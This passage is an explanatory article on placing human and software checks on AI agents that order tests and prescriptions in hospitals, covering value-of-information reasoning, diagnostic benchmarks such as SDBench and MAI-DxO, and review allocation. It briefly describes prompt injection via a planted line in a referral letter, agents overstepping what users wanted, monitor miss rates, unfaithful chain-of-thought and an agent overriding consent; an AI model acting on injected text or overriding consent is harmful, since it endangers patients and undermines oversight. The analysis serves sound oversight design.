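# Human checks on AI agents that act on data, systems and resources in healthcare, pharmaceuticals and defence

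## What an AI agent's actions do, and where a human check can stand

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools that act on the world. When a chatbot answers a question about antibiotics, a person decides what to do with the answer, but an agent with access to a hospital's software can order the antibiotic. Hospitals, drug companies and armed forces have begun to give agents tasks such as ordering tests, renewing prescriptions, planning experiments and handling secret information. Operators and regulators must decide which actions need approval or verification by something other than the agent's own reasoning.

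AI agents have no agreed definition. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and instead describes their common features: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user sets. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on testing such systems, adds that an agent carries information from one step to the next, so a tester has to judge the whole sequence of steps as well as the final answer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out work on patients' records and prescriptions.

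Suppose a hospital ignores the advice. A patient has a fever three days after an operation, and an agent is managing the suspected infection. The agent reads the patient's record, books a scan to look for an abscess, and changes the antibiotic.

### From text to action

A language model only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes tools as the bridge from a model's reasoning to the outside world. In outline, developers give the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. To book a scan, the model writes a request in a fixed format that gives the name of the booking tool, the patient's number, the type of scan and the time. Ordinary software picks up this request and passes it to the hospital's booking system. The system's reply comes back as text, which the model reads before writing its next step. The request has no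 effect until the software passes it on, so an approval step or a blocking rule can be placed before that point.

An external effect is a result of an agent's action outside its own text. The patient's case has all three kinds. Reading the record discloses data, booking the scan uses a resource, and changing the prescription alters the state of a system and soon of a person. Real actions tend to have more than one kind of effect. A CT scan takes a slot that another patient could have had, but it also exposes the patient to radiation, and the request discloses what the agent suspects to the radiology department.

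Disclosure is the easiest effect to overlook, because reading a record doesn't change it. But reading copies the patient's history into the agent's reasoning context, which is everything the model reads and writes while deciding, including instructions, retrieved documents and its own reasoning. From there the history can pass into logs, the agent's long-term memory, or another agent with weaker security. IMDA treats an agent that can only read a database as less risky than one that can write to it, which is right for the database itself but not necessarily for the patient's privacy. Some designs avoid the problem. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, that never receives salaries or bank details. Protected hardware does the calculations, and the agent handles only reference codes and warning flags. An agent treating an infection needs to see more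 than that, though it may not need the patient's name.

The effects also differ in how fully and quickly someone can undo them, and with what consequences. Staff can cancel a scan until the patient is in the machine. They can restore an old prescription without consequences until a nurse gives the first dose of the new one. They can't undo the disclosure of a diagnosis once the recipient has read it.

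### Gathering evidence and advancing the task

Reading the record and booking the scan are meant to gather information, while changing the antibiotic is meant to treat the patient. The distinction comes from a cognitive science study of the video game Tetris. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded every keystroke of people fitting falling shapes into rows, and found that they rotated the shapes more often than placing them required. Some rotations came before the whole shape was on the screen, too early to be part of any plan. Turning a half-visible shape revealed its hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting. Rotating shapes also saved thinking time, because a physical quarter-turn took as little as 100 milliseconds, while imagining one took an estimated 800 to 1,200. Players occasionally pushed a shape to the wall and back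 before dropping it, apparently to count columns, mostly when the drop was long and a mistake more likely.

Kirsh and Maglio called moves like these epistemic actions, which mainly serve to improve the player's thinking, and contrasted them with pragmatic actions, which bring the player closer to the goal. Epistemic actions gather evidence, while pragmatic actions advance the task.

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models and describes three ways to improve the evidence before a decision. An agent can acquire missing evidence, for instance by requesting a blood culture. It can transform evidence it already has. Six days of temperatures scattered through the nursing notes, for example, may reveal a pattern when plotted on one chart with the drug doses. It can also probe, which means changing something to see the response.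 A doctor who suspects that a drug is causing a fever may stop the drug and watch the temperature.

Stopping the drug is both a treatment and a test. Kirsh and Maglio noticed the same overlap in Tetris, where rotating a piece towards its final position may also help the player recognise its shape. They conceded that this often makes the purpose of a move hard to prove. A new antibiotic likewise treats the patient, and the patient's response is evidence about whether the diagnosis was right.

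Even gathering evidence can require a human check, because in a hospital it can use up money, expose private information, subject a patient to radiation or delay another patient's care. An agent playing Tetris could gather evidence almost freely, since a wasted rotation takes a fraction of a second and pressing a key always has the same result. Decision theorists weigh such drawbacks against the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from having a piece of evidence first. The need for a check therefore depends on what an action does outside the agent's text, whatever its purpose. The purpose still matters to the reviewer, but a list of tool calls won't show it. Liu and colleagues want the log to include the pending decision, the evidence before and after the action, and the change in evidence that the agent expected. A reviewer could then see what question a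 scan was supposed to answer, and whether it did.

### What more reasoning cannot supply

Liu and colleagues use a Rubik's cube to explain the limit of reasoning. An agent that sees only one face must turn the cube to learn the colours on the back, no matter how long it reasons about the face it sees.

Suppose the feverish patient once had a severe reaction to penicillin at another hospital, and the record here doesn't mention it. If the agent reasons about the record for longer, it will produce a more polished case for penicillin. The patient, a relative or the other hospital could supply the missing fact, but the agent cannot ask them without a tool for doing so. Mirto and colleagues describe clinical failures of this type, in which an agent bases a plausible recommendation on old laboratory results or an incomplete search of the chart. They also say that step-by-step evidence from agents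 working in clinics is scarce, so nobody can reliably estimate how often these failures happen.

An agent that has the right tool may still not use it when it should. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared when four language models needed a tool with when they called one. The two failed to match in up to 54.0% of cases, and most of the mismatches arose between the model's internal recognition of the need and the call itself. The questions were arithmetic and factual, and 54.0% was the worst result, so the figure is weak evidence about medicine. The finding is still a reason not to rely on an agent to notice gaps in its own evidence and act on them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's institutions, takes a similar view of automated decision systems in general. *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making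 Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, reports that the EDPS considers it a myth that these systems reliably hand over to humans in unusual situations, because most can't accurately judge their own limits.

The agent may also read material that is false or hostile. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. A line planted in a referral letter could steer every later step while the agent's reasoning still looked orderly. IMDA also cautions that a model's written chain of thought may not faithfully explain what it did, so reading that reasoning is a weak safeguard.

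This is the case for outside validation, which is a check by a person, rule system, record or instrument that does not rely on the agent's own account of its reasons. Putting a human at the end of the process doesn't guarantee such a check. A pharmacist who approves the antibiotic based on the agent's summary cannot see what the agent missed. Liu and colleagues argue that when one agent hands work to another, the receiving agent cannot reconstruct by reasoning what the summary left out, and the same is true of people. The pharmacist has to open the other hospital's record or ask the patient.

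### Before, during and after

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve or verify an output or action before it takes effect. For example, an order for a new antibiotic reaches the pharmacy only after the doctor confirms it. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when a ward manager follows the agent's bookings on a screen and can stop one. In retrospective review, a person checks outputs or actions after they have taken effect, as when a pharmacist goes through all or a sample of last week's prescription changes.

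People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* lists both terms, along with human-in-command. datacraft's *Human oversight*, a guide that follows the EU's terms, reserves "in the loop" for human intervention in every decision and extends "on the loop" to cover a person's part in designing the system. Mirto and colleagues apply "human-in-the-loop" to a triage agent that passes high-risk cases to a clinician, a step known as escalation, and closes low-risk cases alone. Under datacraft's stricter definition, that agent has a human in the loop only for the cases it escalates. If a vendor tells a hospital that there is "a human in the loop", the hospital should ask which actions wait for that person.

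Research on testing mostly leaves humans out. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues coded, 190 involved no human, 33 had a human in the loop and 8 had a human on the loop.

Where to put the check depends heavily on whether the action can be undone. Retrospective review can repair only reversible effects; for the rest, it can at best stop the mistake from happening again. Supervision works if the person can step in before the effect occurs, but IMDA doubts that people will often be able to, given how quickly agents act. Approval beforehand is the only one of these checks that can reliably prevent an irreversible effect. IMDA recommends it for irreversible and high-stakes actions, for behaviour outside the normal pattern, and wherever users set their own limits.

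Dayos, a business-software company whose case IMDA reports, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The EDPS (2026) recommends a similar approach in general terms, with heavier and more fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and lighter oversight where it is low.

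The scheme carries over to medicine, except that refusing an action can do more harm there. IMDA suggests that systems refuse an action by default when no supervisor is reachable. Refusing a password reset causes an hour's annoyance, but a patient with a spreading infection may be worse off waiting for the right antibiotic than receiving a second-best one now. A hospital therefore has to look at the case before assuming that blocking an action is safe.

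### People, fixed rules and a second AI

Software can also check an agent's actions. For example, a hospital's ordering software can refuse any penicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy on file. Fatigue doesn't affect a fixed rule like this, and engineers can test it thoroughly, but it relies only on what is in the allergy field and can't catch dangers that nobody wrote a rule for. IMDA prefers rules that the surrounding software enforces to instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent may bypass or "forget". An instruction in the prompt never to prescribe penicillin to allergic patients is part of the agent's reasoning context, so it does not count as outside validation.

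Developers can use a second AI to catch dangers that are hard to write down as rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check on its programming agent, Claude Code. Fixed rules first let through actions that can't modify anything, such as reading a file. Another model then judges the riskier actions that remain. It receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's reasoning, because a persuasive rationale might lead it to approve a bad action. In a test on 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted, it missed 17%. Letting file reads through without review would work badly in a hospital, where reading a file is itself a disclosure.

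Human approval did much worse in a later test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one plainly dangerous command among routine permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the AI check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

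Anthropic was testing its own product in an environment where none of the testers' own code was at risk. A doctor with a patient in the next room has more reason to check, so the 13.6% figure doesn't estimate what doctors catch. There is more reason to take the decline over a session seriously, because it fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Anthropic also found that its users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but people may also judge better when they get one substantial question, such as a treatment plan for the whole infection, than when they get forty small ones. Anthropic still tells users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

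### Two meanings of validation

Since long before AI agents, "validation" in medicine and drug manufacturing has meant documented proof that a system is fit for its use. It concerns the system as a whole and begins before the system goes to work. To validate the infection agent in this sense, the hospital would first state its context of use, meaning the task, users, data and limits. This might be adults on surgical wards, with this record system and these antibiotics. The hospital would then test the agent against that statement and keep the results for an inspector. Outside validation, by contrast, concerns a single action or output, such as one patient's prescription. An agent with excellent test documents can still be about to give penicillin to the wrong patient, and a doctor who catches the error has not shown that the agent is fit for use. "Validation" on its own is best reserved for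 the regulatory sense.

Agents fit that older sense poorly. Mirto and colleagues point out that in ordinary software testing the same test should give the same result, whereas an agent can take different steps from the same starting point, and its behaviour can drift as its memory fills or its model changes. Proof that an agent is fit for use therefore goes out of date unless someone renews it. Little research addresses this problem. Of the 262 papers they reviewed, 14 deal mainly with validity over time, compared with 105 on how agents behave in tests.

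The human check also needs evidence that it works. If the infection agent escalates only uncertain cases to a doctor, the hospital has to show that it has set the right threshold for uncertainty. If the threshold is too high, the agent won't escalate some patients the doctor should have seen, and if it is too low, the agent will escalate so many that the doctor stops reading the cases properly.

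## Ordering medical tests: what evidence costs and what it is worth

A diagnostic agent's reasoning costs nearly nothing, but the tests it orders are expensive. This is the reverse of Tetris, where turning a piece took less time than imagining the turn. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) had a Microsoft system work through difficult medical cases. The language model's computing cost about 15 cents a case, while the tests it ordered usually cost thousands of dollars.

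Tests also affect patients before anyone sees a diagnosis. A clinician may reject the agent's conclusion, but by then the patient has already had a biopsy, for example. The agent therefore needs a way to work out whether each test is worth ordering, and the hospital has to decide which tests the agent can order on its own.

### When a test is worth having

The engineer Ronald Howard set out the standard rule in *Information Value Theory* (1966). First work out how well the best decision would turn out, on average, with the evidence in hand. Then work out how well the best decision would turn out after the test, averaging over the results the test might give. The difference is the value of information, and the test is worth ordering if that value exceeds its cost. Liu and colleagues write the rule as a choice among all the ways of gathering evidence that are open to the agent:

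choose the action *e* that maximises E[V(I_e)] − c(e)

Here I_e is the evidence the agent would have after *e*, V is the expected value of the best decision it could then make, E averages over the possible results, and c(e) is the cost. Deciding without more evidence is also an option and has zero cost.

Suppose 20% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. Treating a sick patient is worth +100 points, treating a well one is worth −30, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without a test, treating everyone yields an average of 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 30 = −4 points per patient, so the best decision is to treat no one, which yields 0.

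The doctor can also order a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which is positive for 90% of sick patients and negative for 90% of well ones. Out of 100 patients, 20 are sick, of whom 18 test positive, and 80 are well, of whom 8 test positive. Treating the 26 positives yields 18 × 100 − 8 × 30 = 1,560 points, or 15.6 per patient. Treating the negatives would lose points, so the doctor does not treat them. The test is worth 15.6 points per patient because it changes what the doctor does. A perfect test would be worth 20 points per patient, which is the most anyone should pay for a test here.

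The same test is worthless when the probability of disease is 1%. Out of 1,000 patients, 9 of the 10 sick ones test positive, along with 99 of the 990 well ones. Treating all 108 would yield 900 − 2,970 = −2,070 points. With these stakes, treatment does more good than harm only when the probability of disease is above about 23%. A positive result raises that probability from 20% to 69%, but from 1% to only about 8%. At 1%, the doctor should therefore withhold treatment whatever the result, so there is no reason to run the test even if it is free. The test is also worthless when the probability beforehand is above about 73%, because the doctor should treat even after a negative result.

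That value of zero depends on the doctor calculating whether a positive result justifies treatment. If the doctor instead treats everyone who tests positive, testing the 1% group does harm, with a loss of 2.07 points per patient. The calculation also needs an accurate starting probability. An agent that puts a patient's probability at 1% when it is really 20% will skip a test worth 15.6 points.

Patients could usually have any of several diseases, so the order of the tests also matters. In *Pandora's Regret*, Flores, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) use a classic result from economics: if each test confirms or rules out one disease for certain, and testing stops once the true disease is found, the cheapest plan is to test in descending order of probability divided by cost. Suppose one disease has a 60% probability and a $1,200 test, and another has a 20% probability and a $100 test. Starting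 with the likelier disease costs $1,200 plus a 40% chance of another $100, or $1,240 on average. Starting with the cheaper test costs $100 plus an 80% chance of another $1,200, or $1,060 on average.

Flores and colleagues use this ordering to grade diagnostic software. Two forecasts can give the true disease the same probability but lead to different testing costs, because one ranks a wrong disease higher and the patient gets tested for that disease first. The basic ordering ignores how fast each disease does damage, so a doctor who suspects an unlikely but rapidly fatal condition may reasonably test for it first, even at a worse ratio.

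### A benchmark that charges for each test

Most medical tests of language models present the whole case at once, so they can't measure whether a model can choose what information to request. Nori and colleagues built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) to measure this, from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published as diagnostic puzzles between 2017 and 2025. The person or AI being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a final diagnosis.

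A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases a finding only when the player requests it. It rejects vague requests, so the player has to order a complete blood count rather than "blood work". The gatekeeper doesn't interpret results, and it releases a decisive finding only when the player orders the exact test that would reveal it.

Players often ordered tests that the published case never mentioned. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but players could tell from this that they were on the wrong track. The researchers then had it invent results that fit the rest of the case, without marking them as invented. Physicians who checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, real and invented, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

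A third model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, using a guide written by physicians. A score of 4 or more counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The model's scores agreed well with those of physicians who graded a sample of the same answers, and were usually lower where the two differed.

A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions and physical examination findings until the player orders a test. To price each test, software translates the order into standard US billing codes and looks them up in a 2023 price list from a large American health system. It finds a match for more than 98% of tests, and a language model estimates the price of the rest. The scheme rewards asking before testing, since ten questions cost the same as one.

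### One model in five roles

Nori and colleagues also built the system they wanted to test, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). A single language model plays a panel of five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate them. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that would add little. Dr. Checklist looks for invalid test names and inconsistencies. After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. In one version, the panel also sees the estimated price of its orders and can cancel them.

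The results below are for OpenAI's o3, the most accurate of the models that ran alone, with GPT-4o and the physicians for comparison.

| Who or what made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
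| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel mainly saved money when used with o3. With no budget set, it cut costs by about 40%, but the gain in accuracy over o3 alone was too small to be statistically significant. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel.

One case shows where the savings came from. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered early on that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital, and asked about it. The patient admitted it and a targeted blood test confirmed it, for a total cost of $795.

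The physicians did badly partly because of the conditions. They worked in Britain or the United States and had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, who would normally refer cases like these to a specialist. Nori and colleagues also told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the answers to published cases are online. In practice doctors look things up and ask colleagues. The 20% figure therefore describes generalists working from memory, and the table does not show that MAI-DxO is four times better than a doctor at work.

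None of the 304 patients was healthy or had something trivial, which is a more serious gap for anyone who wants to let an agent order tests. Each had a disease interesting enough for a medical journal, so searching for something serious was always justified. In a general practice, many patients resemble the 1% group in the worked example, for whom it may be best to order no tests. SDBench's designers acknowledge that it can't measure how often MAI-DxO would send such people for scans or diagnose a disease they didn't have.

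### Later systems

*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents ACTMED, a system that calculates the value of evidence in software, whereas MAI-DxO leaves it to a debate. For each test the patient hasn't had, a language model generates a range of plausible results and estimates how much each would change the probability of disease. ACTMED recommends the test expected to change that probability most, and stops when no remaining test is likely to change it enough to matter. A clinician reviews each recommendation, carries out the test and enters the result.

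In trials on hepatitis and diabetes data, ACTMED with three tests per patient was more accurate than the same language model given every test result. The surplus results seem to distract the model. Howard's theory holds that free information can never hurt, but it assumes a perfect reasoner who ignores what is irrelevant, and language models don't reason perfectly. A hospital therefore has a reason to limit testing even when it can afford every test.

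ACTMED, however, measures how much a test result changes the probability of disease, not how useful that change is. In the 1% group, a positive result raises the probability from 1% to 8%, which is informative but does not change the decision. The stopping rule should screen out many such tests, but it uses 50% as the threshold between sick and well for every disease. The relevant threshold in the worked example was 23%, and it would be lower still for a disease that is deadly and easy to treat. The formula also includes a cost for each test, covering money, invasiveness and delay, but Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues gave every test the same cost in their experiments because realistic figures would have needed expert clinical input.

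*GraphDx* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does use different costs for different tests. Its system stores medical knowledge as a network that links diseases to symptoms, and symptoms to the tests that can confirm them. It scores each test by how well its findings would separate the leading diagnoses, then divides that score by one plus the product of the test's price level and its invasiveness. On 200 cases from hospital records, with the DeepSeek-V3 model, GraphDx reached an acceptable diagnosis in 83.0% of cases at an average cost of $341. The model alone did so in 56.8% of cases, at $737. Tan and colleagues also ran MAI-DxO on the same model, and it did worse than the model alone. It reached an acceptable diagnosis in 45.0% of cases at $1,497, and 30.5% of its diagnoses were rated harmful, compared with 18.8% for the model alone and 5.7% for GraphDx.

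The designers of the rival system produced these figures using their own simulated patients and prices estimated by a language model. When medical experts checked 143 of the price estimates, the average error was $226, which is large next to a total bill of $341. Even so, MAI-DxO's collapse on weaker models means that a hospital that switches to a cheaper model can't assume it will get the gains Nori and colleagues reported with every sufficiently capable model they tried. *CDPR* (2026) also casts doubt on debate between models as a way to save money. It compared trained test-ordering models with systems in which several models deliberate, and found that deliberation raised the cost of examinations because each round tended to produce requests for more confirmation. A small model trained to order tests averaged 47.4% accuracy over three sets of cases, slightly ahead of the much larger GPT-5.4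 at 45.3%, and had the lowest costs.

Microsoft published new results for MAI-DxO in *Science* in October 2026. A Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), gives the system's accuracy on the 304 journal cases as 83%, about the same as in 2025. The comparison with physicians is fairer than before because generalists were also tested with access to textbooks and internet search. They got 36% right with that access and 22% from memory. On records from an American emergency department, which are closer to everyday medicine, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

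Specialists, who would normally see the journal cases, again took no part in the study, according to the Chinese report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026). The same report attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying models, with a further contribution from the panel. Microsoft also put the system's costs at a third to a half of the alternative's, which was physicians according to IT之家 but existing systems according to 박.

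EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that a simulation can't establish what happens to patients. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) describes a study that Microsoft has arranged at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's recommendations with those of physicians. The simulation's 304 puzzles could not show whether the system orders tests sensibly for ordinary patients, but this study may help to settle that.

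### What a price leaves out

The price of a medical test often reflects its burden on the patient, but not always. Nori and colleagues used money as a stand-in for invasiveness, waiting time and other burdens, reasoning that burdensome tests tend to be expensive. *SCOPE-AD* (2026), which describes an agent that chooses tests for Alzheimer's disease, lists prices that don't fit this pattern. A structural MRI scan costs $1,431, an analysis of spinal fluid $574, and a test for variants of the APOE gene $283. The MRI is the most expensive but, for most people, the least troubling. Collecting spinal fluid requires a needle in the lower back. The gene test needs only a blood or saliva sample, but it can reveal a raised risk of Alzheimer's that the patient may not want to know about and that their children may share. An agent that minimised dollars would favour the gene test most and the MRI least,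 which is the wrong order for many patients.

GraphDx multiplies a test's price by its invasiveness, so invasiveness hardly counts when the test is cheap. Its instructions also class both X-rays and blood tests as non-invasive and of minimal risk. That is reasonable for a single chest X-ray, but less so for an agent that may order scans for thousands of people, or for a patient who has already had six CT scans this year at other hospitals.

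It is hard to put a dollar value on delay because it depends on the patient. Nori and colleagues compared two ways of running MAI-DxO on the 56 newest cases. The system spent $3,991 per case when it ordered one test at a time and waited for each result, and $5,084 when it could order up to three together, with identical accuracy. The clinicians who advised the researchers still preferred batches, because they mean less discomfort and waiting for the patient and suit the way laboratories work. Saving a day could be worth far more than the extra $1,093 for the feverish patient with a suspected abscess, but probably not for someone who has had a rash for two years.

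Incidental findings are results that nobody was looking for, such as a small shadow on the lung in a scan of the abdomen. Most turn out to be harmless, but finding that out can take further scans or a biopsy, which carry their own risks and aren't included in the price of the first scan. As in the 1% example, the harm comes from acting on false positives, not from the test itself. SDBench probably understates this problem, since an invented result that fits the case is unlikely to contain an incidental finding. The value-of-information rule can in principle account for incidental findings, as long as the calculation includes everything that doctors will do in response.

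Radiation, delay and incidental findings are costs because a large enough benefit can outweigh them. But if a patient understands what a spinal tap could show and refuses it, the test is ruled out, however valuable its result would be. Liu and colleagues make a similar point in passing when they say that their single cost figure is shorthand for several costs, and that privacy and safety may act as constraints. The formula subtracts costs, whereas a constraint removes an action from the set of options until someone has met a condition. Privacy can be a small cost, as when slightly more staff see a blood result, or a constraint, as when a patient hasn't agreed to a gene test.

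Only a rule outside an agent's calculation can prevent it from overriding consent. If developers instead include a large penalty for acting without consent, a sufficiently confident agent will eventually calculate a benefit that exceeds the penalty.

### Who may order a test

The law already limits who may order many medical tests. In the United States, federal rules require laboratories to have a request from an authorised person, and each state decides who that is. States usually authorise doctors and often nurse practitioners, and some let patients order certain blood tests themselves. In Britain, the law requires a registered health professional to refer the patient for an X-ray or CT scan, and a practitioner, often a radiologist, to justify the radiation before the scan goes ahead. In Germany, only a doctor may carry out a medical genetic test, and the patient has to consent in writing.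 American insurers also require prior authorisation for many expensive scans, but they do so to decide whether to pay.

These arrangements assume that an identifiable person is responsible for the order. The simplest way to fit an agent into them is to have it draft orders for a clinician to sign, as ACTMED does. Three clinicians and two senior medical students reviewed ACTMED's choices and judged 94.5% of them reasonable. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure whether a busy doctor would notice the unreasonable ones.

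Signing every order also uses up the doctor's attention, and under the value-of-information rule a review is useful only if it could change the order. Almost nobody would refuse a blood count for a patient with a fever, so having a doctor approve each one gains very little and uses up patience the doctor will need when reviewing a biopsy order. Hospitals already avoid this with standing orders, which are policies a doctor approves in advance. They allow a nurse, for example, to record a heart tracing for anyone who arrives with chest pain. An agent could work under the same kind of policy, with ordinary software checking that each order falls within it.

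That requires the agent to choose from a fixed list. MAI-DxO can ask for any test in its own words, but *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) criticises such free-form requests as harder to audit clinically and prefers a fixed list of evidence types. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues likewise suggest limiting an agent to tests clinically approved for the suspected condition. However, a fixed list may lack the unusual question that solves the case, such as whether the patient drank the hand sanitiser. A sensible compromise is to let the agent ask any question but restrict the tests it can order.

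Some tests should wait for a person's approval even when their expected value is high. The clearest cases are tests that can injure the patient, such as biopsies, spinal taps and anything done under sedation. Genetic tests should also wait, because nobody can take back what they disclose, as should tests for which the law or the patient's own wishes require specific consent. Scans with a substantial dose of radiation need at least the justification that the law requires, and more thought for children and pregnant women. A high expected value is a good reason to ask the patient and the doctor quickly, but it can't replace their answer, partly because the agent calculated it from a record that may omit important facts, such as a blood thinner the patient takes.

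A published transcript of MAI-DxO shows what happens without such a rule. The patient, a 63-year-old woman, had breathlessness, swelling, and thickened tissue around her heart and kidneys. After three rounds of questions and a set of cheap blood tests, the panel ordered a biopsy of the tissue around a kidney, with a CT scan to guide the needle. Dr. Stewardship approved it as essential. The biopsy may well have been the right choice, and no one was harmed because the case was simulated. But the same language model proposed the biopsy and played Dr. Stewardship, in the same reasoning context, so a hospital that saw "approved" in the log could easily mistake this for outside validation.

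A doctor's approval covers only the tests that the agent orders. If the agent wrongly puts a patient's risk at 1% and decides that no test is worthwhile, no request reaches the doctor. Pressure to save money makes such omissions more likely, a risk that Tan and colleagues acknowledge. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) limits how often an agent may be wrong when it stops testing. In its experimental design, which uses records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain, the agent should settle at least 70% of cases by itself, with no more than 25% of those diagnoses wrong. That error rate is a research target that no emergency department would accept, but this kind of limit does apply to the tests the agent leaves out.

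A cruder remedy that hospitals can use now is to require minimum tests for certain symptoms. A rule that every adult with chest pain gets an ECG doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of the risk. For less clear-cut symptoms, a clinician can review a sample of the patients the agent decided not to test, and call back anyone who should have been tested. This works for diseases that progress slowly, but for fast ones the call comes too late, so the rules have to require the minimum tests from the start.

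## Deciding which diagnoses a clinician must review

After an agent makes a diagnosis from test results, the hospital has to decide whether a doctor must check it before anyone acts on it. Checking every diagnosis would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and the doctors' attention could fade, as it did among Anthropic's testers. A hospital could instead have doctors check all but the safest diagnoses, but it would need a reliable way to identify those.

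Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, looked for a method that works with Qwen3.5-4B, a language model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers without sending records elsewhere. They compared their method with two existing signals. The first is the probability the model gave to the words of its diagnosis as it wrote them. When the researchers accepted the half of the cases with the highest probabilities, 89.8% of the accepted diagnoses were right, not much better than the 84.0% for all cases. The second is how well the agent's answers match when it repeats the whole consultation five times. Accepting the cases with the best match raised the figure to 98.9%, but this takes five times the computing. Their method also reached 98.9%, with a single consultation.

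### Scoring the evidence with the diagnosis hidden

In the study's main tests, the agent questions a simulated patient, orders examinations, blood tests and scans, and submits a diagnosis within ten rounds. Software then removes the agent's reasoning and proposed diagnosis from the file, leaving the conversation with the patient, the examination findings, the laboratory results and the imaging reports. The same language model reads this file and rates whether the evidence is enough to support a diagnosis. As in Anthropic's check on its programming agent, hiding the reasoning keeps a persuasive but mistaken argument from swaying the rating.

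The rating has five levels, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient", worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The model doesn't write out an answer. Software reads the probability *p* that the model gives to each level and takes the weighted average:

score = 0 × p₁ + 0.25 × p₂ + 0.5 × p₃ + 0.75 × p₄ + 1 × p₅

This method gave each of the 551 patients in the main group a different score. When the researchers had the model write a number between 0 and 1 instead, it gave more than 60% of cases either 1.0 or 0.95, which left no clear place to set a cutoff.

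Language models also lean towards some options whatever the evidence. To measure this, the researchers replaced the evidence with three meaningless entries, including empty text and "N/A", and recorded how strongly the model favoured each level. They then corrected the probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ − bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ − bⱼ)

Here ℓᵢ is the raw score the model gives level *i* for the real patient, and bᵢ is the average raw score it gives that level for the meaningless entries. Subtracting raw scores amounts to dividing probabilities. Suppose the model gives the five levels 5%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 50% for a patient, but 10%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 40% when it has no evidence. Dividing the first set by the second and rescaling the results to total 100% gives about 12%, 12%, 12%, 35% and 29%. The score falls from 0.79 to 0.65 because the correction removes the model's tendency to favour high levels even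 without evidence about the patient.

A high score means the evidence is enough for a diagnosis, but the agent may still make the wrong one. One patient had gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder. All five runs found the same ultrasound results, and four led to the correct diagnosis, acute cholecystitis. In the first run, the agent diagnosed biliary colic, which is pain from gallstones without inflammation. The wrong diagnosis passed because the evidence scored 0.853 and the score doesn't take the diagnosis into account.

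### Calibration and the three tiers

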